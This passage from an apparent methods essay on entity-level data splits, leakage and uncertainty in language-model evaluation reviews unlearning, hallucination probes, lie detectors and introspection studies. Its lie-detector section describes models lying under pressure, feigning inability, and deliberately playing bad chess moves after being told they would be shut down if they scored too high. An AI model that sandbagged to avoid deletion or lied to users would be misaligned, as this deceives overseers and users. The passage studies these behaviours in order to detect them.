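The split holds out facts rather than entities. For the birthdays, holding out a fact also holds out a person, since each person has one birthday. An early version of the dataset contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the birthdays after unlearning in that version. Deeb and Roger corrected the dataset after a reviewer asked about duplicates. They don't explain how the duplicates caused this, and copying a namesake's birthday would have given the wrong year.

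The retraining facts could have given away some of the held-out ones. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by retraining a model that had never learned any of them, and its best score was 31.2%. The same check is impossible for historical events because any base model already knows something about them, and a random split can put two events from the same war on opposite sides. They split the other datasets more strictly, putting different groups of MMLU subjects on different sides and cutting the WMDP questions from 3,260 to 785 to remove any that seemed to overlap. Recovery was high on all three datasets, so leakage is unlikely to explain much of it.

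A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some birthdays but not others. They taught it the birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts should have remained in the first. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% before retraining and 83% after, which shows that the test can uncover fairly selective hiding.

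### Detectors that read a model's activations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes. To be useful, the detectors have to recognise fabrication in general, including in answers about entities not in their training data.

The researchers gave open models thousands of prompts that call for long factual answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then used web search to check the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported or not. The simplest detector is a linear probe that scores each token, and an entity's score is the highest token score in its name. A stronger version also makes small changes to the model. On answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the stronger version reached an AUC of 0.90, while measures of the model's uncertainty reached at most 0.71.

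Obeso and colleagues split the data by prompt. They set aside 2,000 prompts for testing and drew the training prompts from the other 22,000 or so. They describe no step that separates entities, and the training and test sets almost certainly share some. Many of the prompts come from a list of 1,000 narrow topics with 20 questions on each, so each test question from this list has 19 others on the same topic. For each of the two main models, the researchers sampled 8,000 of the roughly 24,000 prompts for training. If they sampled at random, the chance that none of those 19 questions was used for training is about $(2/3)^{19}$, or 0.05%. Famous entities such as Martin Luther King Jr. probably also come up under many topics.

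The short trivia questions may leak more directly. Obeso and colleagues kept each model's training and test questions apart, but they trained the main detectors on answers from all the models together, and one model's test questions could be among another's training questions. This makes the AUC of 0.98 on trivia harder to trust than the 0.90 on long answers.

Names that appear in both the training and test sets could help a detector, because real entities recur across answers and fabricated ones mostly don't. A detector that had only memorised which names were usually supported would do better than chance. Memorisation can't get every label right, though, because the labels depend on context. For example, a real judge linked to the wrong case should count as unsupported.

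The scientist questions used by Tong and colleagues show how large the effect can be. The earlier figures for Llama covered only questions on which the model demonstrably knew the relevant facts. On the full set, the gap for the detector that reads activations was even larger, and it also appeared with two other models:

| Model under study | AUROC, random split | AUROC, people kept apart |
|---|---|---|
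| Llama | 0.808 | 0.626 |
| Mistral | 0.788 | 0.585 |
| Qwen | 0.783 | 0.565 |

The paper describes this comparison as unfinished for Mistral and Qwen, so those figures deserve less weight. Tong and colleagues also trained three activation-reading detectors on the scientists and applied them to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The detectors' AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.68, compared with 0.93 for Tong and colleagues' own word-removal method. They caution that shared people may not be the only reason for this difference.

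Obeso and colleagues' detectors held up much better on unfamiliar material. For Llama-3.3-70B, the stronger version scored 0.91 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions not used in training, and 0.875 on mathematics problems, which contain hardly any names to memorise. Memorised names therefore can't explain most of these detectors' performance. But scores on different tasks aren't comparable, so these results don't show how much the overlap inflated the 0.90 score.

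A direct check would be easy because the labels already mark every entity. One could compute the AUC separately for names that occur in the training answers and names that don't. Familiar names may also be easier to judge, so the uncertainty measures, which involve no training on labelled answers, can serve as a control. If familiar names raise the trained detector's AUC much more than they raise that of the uncertainty measures, the detector has probably memorised some of those names.

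A model is more likely to generate false claims about an entity if it learned little about that entity in pretraining, so its familiarity with a name is a valid signal for a detector to use. The split should therefore keep the test names out of the detector's training data, but not out of the model's pretraining data.

The detector could still have learned to spot obscurity instead of falsehood. When Claude couldn't find enough information about an entity, Obeso and colleagues counted the entity as fabricated. True but obscure details could therefore be labelled as fabricated, and the model is probably unfamiliar with those details too, so a detector of obscurity would score well even on new names. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in unaltered text, so mistakes of this kind may be fairly common. Familiarity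 can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that surname cues made models confident about people who didn't exist.

### Lie detectors

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore asked models questions in a neutral way to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. They collected about 200,000 examples across 12 settings and eight families of models. The models contradicted facts they had stated correctly, pretended to lack abilities, agreed with users' mistakes and gave false explanations for their answers.

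The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, hardly better than asking the original model.

In one setting, the model plays a public relations representative for the Duggar family, and a user asks whether one of the sons went to prison. If they had split the data by entity instead, this family would be in the test set and other families and companies would be in the training set. Both sets would still contain the same kind of role, pressure and evasive style, and the detector could learn to associate these with lies.

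Other settings have even stronger cues and no entities to separate. In the chess setting, the lying model has been told that its developers will shut it down and delete it if its rating goes above 1,200, and it then picks a bad move. The honest version has no such threat, so a detector that looks for the threat will work on any new position. In another setting, examples in the prompt teach the model to choose whichever answer has a star next to it, and the model lies by giving an explanation that doesn't mention the star. A detector can look for a star next to the chosen answer, whatever the question is about.

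If the researchers had held out only entities, the score would probably have stayed close to 0.95, and they might have concluded that they had a general lie detector. They had to hold out the type of lie, which corresponds to a domain in the earlier table of held-out units.

Even a whole setting may be too small a unit to hold out. The detector did well on chess after training on a setting where models falsely claimed they couldn't make pictures out of text characters, and both settings involve pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that superficial similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. If a researcher randomly splits 12 settings in half, two related settings have a $6/11$ (55%) chance of landing on opposite sides. Keeping similar settings on the same side, as Gupta did with corporate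 families, would give a stricter test.

The labels are the strongest reason to doubt the result. GPT-5 checked the candidate lies and changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in cases where a model defended its own earlier statements. Some of the remaining "lies" may be reflexes, such as going along with the user when unsure, and a model playing a role may not be contradicting anything it believes. A detector can learn the labelling patterns of each training setting, but these won't help in a setting that was labelled differently. Inconsistent labels, rather than a failure to recognise lies, could therefore explain part of the drop from 0.95.

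That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers simply asked it. The labels must be consistent enough for a capable model to follow. The negative result may be specific to smaller models and to their training, a light form of fine-tuning for only five passes. Attempts to fine-tune larger models were inconclusive, partly because there was little room for improvement.

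A model can't lie about an invented person unless the prompt gives the true facts, so a test of factual lies needs entities that the model already knows from pretraining. If the test used only unfamiliar names, many of the false answers would be honest mistakes.

### Self-report

If a model could report accurately on its own internal states, researchers could learn about those states by asking it. Several recent experiments seem to show that models have some of this ability, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence is weaker than it looks.

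In one of these experiments, Li Ji-An and colleagues ran short descriptions of everyday actions through a model and sorted them into two groups by the model's activations along a chosen direction. They then gave the model some descriptions labeled by group and had it predict the labels of new ones. Since the labels came from the model's activations, correct predictions might suggest that it can observe those activations.

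The test descriptions were new, so the model couldn't have copied their labels. But this doesn't settle how it found them. Write $x$ for a description, $h(x)$ for the activations it produces and $g$ for the rule that turns activations into a label. The label is

$$y=g(h(x)),$$

which depends on nothing except $x$. A model could predict it by consulting $h(x)$, or it could notice from the examples that descriptions of cruel acts get one label and descriptions of kind acts get the other. Both methods work equally well on new descriptions. Choosing descriptions about different people wouldn't help either, because kindness and cruelty are the same whoever is involved.

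Singh and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on the vectors that represent the words before the model processes them. The classifier had no access to the activations that determined the labels, yet it matched or beat the model when given the same number of examples. They also repeated a version of the experiment with a meaningless direction, which they made by fitting it to randomly shuffled labels. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

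The second result is the weaker argument because a direction fitted to random labels may be unlike anything the model normally uses, and a model that could observe some of its states might still fail to observe that one. The classifier is the better argument, but it shows only that the task doesn't require introspection, not that the model solved it the way the classifier did. Singh and colleagues don't claim that a better version of the experiment is impossible.

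The other self-report experiment they re-examined uses real entities. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false statement, for example that the artist George Auriol worked in London, then asked where he worked. They measured how strongly the correct answer (Paris) and the false one showed up in the activations, divided the results into three levels, and asked the models to predict the level from examples. On a test set with equal numbers of each level, where guessing gives 33%, the models were right 39% to 47% of the time.

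Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the initial vectors for two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London", with no sign that anyone had made a false statement. It was right 49% to 53% of the time. They suspect it used how common the names are, since models are harder to mislead about well-known entities. If so, a classifier can use pretraining exposure as a shortcut even in a test of introspection.

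An entity-level split would be worth adding here. Singh and colleagues divided the 900 examples into random halves, so the same names could occur in both and the classifier may have memorised some. It also trained on at least 450 examples, while the models had 30 in the prompt. If the classifier still did well with new names, that would strengthen the explanation based on how common the names are. If it fell to chance, its success would have come from memorising names, which the models could hardly have done with 30 examples.

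To test whether a model consults its internal states, a researcher has to change those states without changing the input. Jack Lindsey did this at Anthropic by adding a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so the model could not get the answer from the prompt. But a model might answer yes whenever anything seems unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of the trials with the obsession prompt. Llama-3.1-70B was better at distinguishing injections from ordinary trials, but it performed near chance when it could also choose "prompt manipulation" as an answer.

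Lindsey tested Claude models that Singh and colleagues had no access to, so his result may still hold for those. The open models were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Even a model that passed the stricter test might have only a simple detector for injected vectors, which is less than most people mean by introspection.

Researchers can also keep the answer out of the input by asking a model about random facts about itself. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive result, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose between products on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had randomly chosen preferences, such as how much weight to give a flat's size, and the training data contained only the choices. The weights the model reported when asked had a correlation of 0.54 with those behind its choices. Models without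 the fine-tuning could not guess the weights from the question (the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01). Further fine-tuning on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.74 for imaginary people those reports did not cover.

Here held-out people support the claim, because the preferences are random and the model cannot infer them from the question. How the model produces the reports remains uncertain. Fine-tuning on the choices may have stored a description of each person's preferences, which the model could recall without observing how it makes a decision.

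## How to analyse and report the results

A score on held-out entities does not by itself show how much fine-tuning helped, because the base model might have done nearly as well. In a hypothetical example, a researcher fine-tunes a model to answer questions about companies and gives it a page of the company's accounts with each question. The test covers companies from the fine-tuning data (with new questions), real companies held out of that data, and invented companies with made-up accounts.

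| Test questions about | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training companies | not measured | 96 | unknown |
| Real held-out companies | 62 | 84 | 22 |
| Invented companies | 50 | 71 | 21 |

### Training companies against held-out ones

After fine-tuning, the model does 12 points better on the training companies than on other real ones. The obvious explanation is memorisation during fine-tuning. The gap estimates how many right answers depend on having trained on the company. The the share of answers the model recalled may be higher than 12%, since it may also have recalled answers that it could have read in the accounts. The formal version of the gap is counterfactual memorisation, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) defines as the expected accuracy on an example when it is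 in the training data, minus the expected accuracy when it isn't.

The table compares different companies, so the estimate is right only if the questions about the two groups are equally difficult. Random assignment makes the difficulty equal on average, but a split by connected components may not. The researcher should have run the base model on the questions about training companies. A score near 62% would make it unlikely that difficulty explains the gap, while a score of 70% would suggest that much of the gap existed before fine-tuning, as it did for Gemma in the name-recognition results of Sarkar and colleagues.

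One extra training run removes the need to assume equal difficulty. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained two copies of a model on opposite halves of a set of programming tasks, each of which depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. Each task was in only one copy's training data, so it served as its own control. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. A researcher could divide the companies in the same way and compare each company's score under the two models.

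The new questions also have to cover new facts. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately fine-tuned four small models on 100 test questions each. Relative to questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen. If the new questions about companies in the training set are old ones reworded, the 96% partly measures recall of the training answers.

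A gap can also appear because the model gets worse on everything else. In one of Opoku and Banahene's runs, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the untouched questions, so much of its apparent benefit from the leak was protection against that damage. In the example, accuracy on held-out companies rose, so general damage does not explain the gap.

### Real companies against invented ones

The model also does 13 points better on real held-out companies than on invented ones. It's tempting to read this as the contribution of pretraining exposure to the fine-tuned model's success. But the base model already had a 12-point gap, so fine-tuning added only one point:

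$$(84-62)-(71-50)=1.$$

The original 12 points could reflect information about real companies in the model's pretraining data, the difficulty of unfamiliar names, or some oddity in the made-up accounts. The researcher can interpret the gains from fine-tuning without deciding which. Fine-tuning helped almost as much on the made-up companies, which can't have been in the pretraining data, as on the real ones, which may have been, so the gain carries over to entities absent from that data.

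The 21-point gain on invented companies is the best evidence here because the model had no stored facts about them to retrieve, whether or not real companies are easier. The model may still have learned only something modest, such as a shortcut or the expected answer format. If the base model lost marks for replying in whole sentences, adding a few worked examples to its prompt would give a fairer baseline.

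If accuracy on invented companies had risen only from 50% to 54%, with the other scores unchanged, the gap between real and invented companies would have grown from 12 points to 30. Accuracy would have risen by 22 points on real companies and 4 on invented ones. Most of the improvement on real companies would depend on something that invented ones lack. Better access to knowledge from pretraining would be the most likely explanation.

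Fine-tuning could also narrow the gap. If accuracy on invented companies had reached 82%, the model might have learned to rely on the accounts instead of its memory.

The results should include both groups' scores, because the difference between them doesn't show which one changed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how much more probability a model assigns to real things being real than to invented things being real. The difference was 0.94 for the original model and 0.62 after one kind of fine-tuning. The probability for real things had hardly changed, so the fall came mainly from a higher probability for invented ones. The difference alone could also have meant that the probability for real things had dropped.

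### What the comparison of gains assumes

Comparing gains removes any constant difference in difficulty between the real and invented companies, but it assumes that the real companies would have gained as much as the invented ones without pretraining exposure. This assumption, which economists call parallel trends, can hold on one scale and fail on another. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, advise researchers to justify it for the scale they use unless the groups are as good as randomly assigned, and researchers cannot randomly assign which companies are real.

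The choice of scale matters in the example. Fine-tuning removed 58% of the errors on real companies (from 38% of answers to 16%) but only 42% of those on invented ones (from 50% to 29%). The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose by a factor of 3.2 for real companies and 2.4 for invented ones. On both scales, accuracy improved clearly more for real companies. *Discourse on measurement* describes the same problem in memory experiments, where equal effects on memory strength can look unequal when measured as recall rates.

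I don't think either scale is simply the right one. We can safely conclude that fine-tuning helped with unknown companies, because accuracy on them rose by 21 points. The stronger conclusion, that exposure added almost nothing to the gain on real companies, holds only if gains are measured in percentage points. With the altered numbers, where invented companies gained only 4 points, real companies gained far more on every scale.

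Matching the invented companies to the real ones in industry, size, length of accounts and type of question helps support the assumption. If the researcher can't remove some differences between the groups, the researcher should make weaker claims. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports success rates for GPT-4.1's forecasts of 74.4% for periods before its stated knowledge boundary and 72.8% for periods after it. The periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so the study does not treat the small difference in success rates as evidence that contamination had little effect.

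Scores from before fine-tuning also need careful interpretation, especially on a public benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Such a model may start with a high score on the real companies and have little room to improve.

### Why the number of entities matters

Suppose the 84% comes from 2,000 questions, ten about each of 200 companies. If the answers were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) would be 0.8 points. But the ten questions about a company involve the same name and accounts. If the accounts have an unusual layout, the model may get most of the ten wrong.

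The within-entity correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between companies and not between questions about the same company. With $B$ questions per company, the variance of the average score grows by a factor called the design effect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the standard approximation:

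$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(B-1).$$

With $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$. The 2,000 questions then carry about as much information as 540 independent ones, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times0.16}{540}}\approx0.016,$$

or 1.6 points, twice the naive figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 87%.

Writing more questions about the same companies would hardly help. Asking 100 questions about each of the 200 companies would make the test ten times as long but raise its effective size only from 540 to about 650. Spreading the original 2,000 questions over 400 companies would raise the effective size to about 910.

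A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) generates about 45 questions from each of its industrial maintenance rules. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so thousands of questions were equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. The correct confidence interval was six times as wide as the naive one, and none of the four closest comparisons between leading models was statistically significant.

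The researcher can also calculate the standard error directly from the scores, without estimating $\rho$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ about company $c$, $\bar{s}$ the average score and $n$ the number of questions, the formula is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_i(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Bigr)^2}.$$

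The inner sum adds up how far each of a company's scores lies above or below the average. Scores that tend to fall on the same side of the average produce a large total, which squaring weights heavily, while scores on opposite sides partly cancel. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another such test. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) computes clustered and paired intervals.

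If the split kept whole corporate families together, the family should be the cluster, because related companies may share the same difficulties.

With few clusters, the formula tends to give errors that are too small. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. For smaller tests, Anglin recommends using the effective sample size and basing the interval on the number of people (here, companies) instead of the number of texts. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, this raised the share of intervals that contained the true value from 93.0% to 94.7%, close to the intended 95%.

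### Uncertainty in the gains

The model answers the same questions before and after fine-tuning, so the researcher should calculate the change on each question and the standard error of those changes. This is more precise than treating the two scores as unrelated, because some questions are hard both times. It also usually removes much of the clustering. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of models on a test with 14 large subject categories. The median design effect for the paired differences was 1.9, but it was 31.5 for one pair because those models differed mainly in particular subjects.

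In the same example, suppose fine-tuning changed 27% of the answers about real companies from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, which gives the gain of 22 points. For invented companies, again with 2,000 questions on 200 companies, the figures are 26% and 5%, a gain of 21 points. If the changes have a within-company correlation of 0.1, each gain has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

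Real and invented companies are separate groups, so the standard error of the difference between their gains combines the standard errors of both. The difference is 1 point with a standard error of 2.3, and its 95% interval runs from about −3.4 to 5.4. The data are compatible both with no extra gain on real companies and with an extra gain of 5 points. Miller's formula for planning a test implies that this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 points. Detecting smaller differences with the same reliability would require more companies.

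These intervals treat the 200 companies as a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider population of such questions. A shop that tests its model on all 500 of its products has no sampling error from the choice of products, but an entity-level split usually supports a claim about untested entities.

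Keller and colleagues estimate the wider kind of accuracy with mixed models, which can include a separate difficulty for each item. These models often use log-odds, so they might show a larger gain for real companies even when the gains in percentage points are nearly equal. It is best to choose the scale before seeing the results.

### Repeating the split

All the intervals so far concern one fine-tuned model and one split of the companies. Another training run would give a different model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was about 4.3 points on the least stable task and less than 0.3 on the most stable.

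Retraining on the same split averages out variation between training runs, but every run is tested on the same companies. If those companies happen to be easy, every run will score too high. When Opoku and Banahene trained each model with three more seeds, the interval for their main result did not get narrower, because every run used the same test questions. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that changing the split caused much more variation than changing a network's random starting weights.

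The seed should therefore also determine which companies are held out. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured the benefit of repeated splits in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, whose experiments included fine-tuning language models on restaurant and shop reviews. On their real datasets, averaging over 20 splits reduced the noise from the choice of test records as much as using a single test set up to 11 times larger would have. They split by record, so the benefit could differ for entity-level splits.

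Repetition also exposes failures that a single run can miss. In Eve and colleagues' experiment, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most splits but had a lower average score because it occasionally failed to learn the task.

Five splits are a reasonable start if the budget allows. Each needs its own audit and preferably a new set of invented companies, since the peculiarities of a reused set would affect every result. The scores are not independent, because the same companies appear in more than one split. By a common approximation that Eve and colleagues discuss, averaging five splits that each hold out 20% of the data reduces the standard error to about 60% of its value for one split, whereas treating the scores as independent would give 45%. The average describes how well the fine-tuning method works, so anyone who plans to release a particular model should also report that model's own score.

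Two or three training runs are worthwhile even if the budget allows only one split, but the report should state exactly what varied between them. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), for example, explains that its seeds changed the starting weights but not the order of the training data, so the full variation is probably larger than its error bars.

### What to disclose

Someone who wants to check a claim about new entities needs to know at least the following:

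- **The split:** which kind of entity it separates, which kinds may recur, and how the researcher matched different names for the same entity.
- **Its size:** the number of entities and records in each part, the records dropped, and how well known the entities in each part are.
- **The audit:** what the researcher searched for and any overlap that remains.
- **The base model:** its exact version, its training cutoff, and whether anyone can search its pretraining data.
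- **The invented entities:** how many there are, how the researcher made them, and how they compare with the real ones.
- **The scores:** results before and after fine-tuning for every group, with the prompts and scoring rules.
- **The simple baselines:** accuracy from always giving the most common answer, and accuracy without the supporting text.
- **The uncertainty:** clustered standard errors, the number of clusters, and intervals for the gains and for the difference between them.
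- **The repetitions:** the number of splits and training runs, what each seed changed, and the individual results.
- **The plan:** which comparisons and which scale the researcher chose before seeing the results.

For many models, researchers will have to enter "unknown" for the pretraining data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored what developers disclose about pretraining, and no release earned credit for reporting the overlap between training and test data. According to the checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should name the sources of variation that their error bars cover, such as the split or the starting weights, and say whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

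### Three overclaims, rewritten

The claim "The model generalises to unseen companies" leaves out which training data the companies were absent from and what information the model was given. The example supports a narrower claim: "When the question came with a page of accounts, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 62% to 84% on real companies absent from the fine-tuning data, and from 50% to 71% on invented companies."

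An audit of the fine-tuning data can't establish that "the test is free of contamination, because no company appears in both training and test data." A better version is: "A search for known names and aliases found no test company in the fine-tuning data. The base model's pretraining data is not public and probably covers many of the real companies."

A small difference between the gains on real and invented companies does not prove that the gains are equal, so it cannot establish that "knowledge from pretraining played no part in the improvement." The researcher could write: "Accuracy rose by 22 points on real companies and 21 on invented ones, a difference of 1 point (95% interval −3.4 to 5.4, from one split and one training run). The share of errors removed was larger for real companies."
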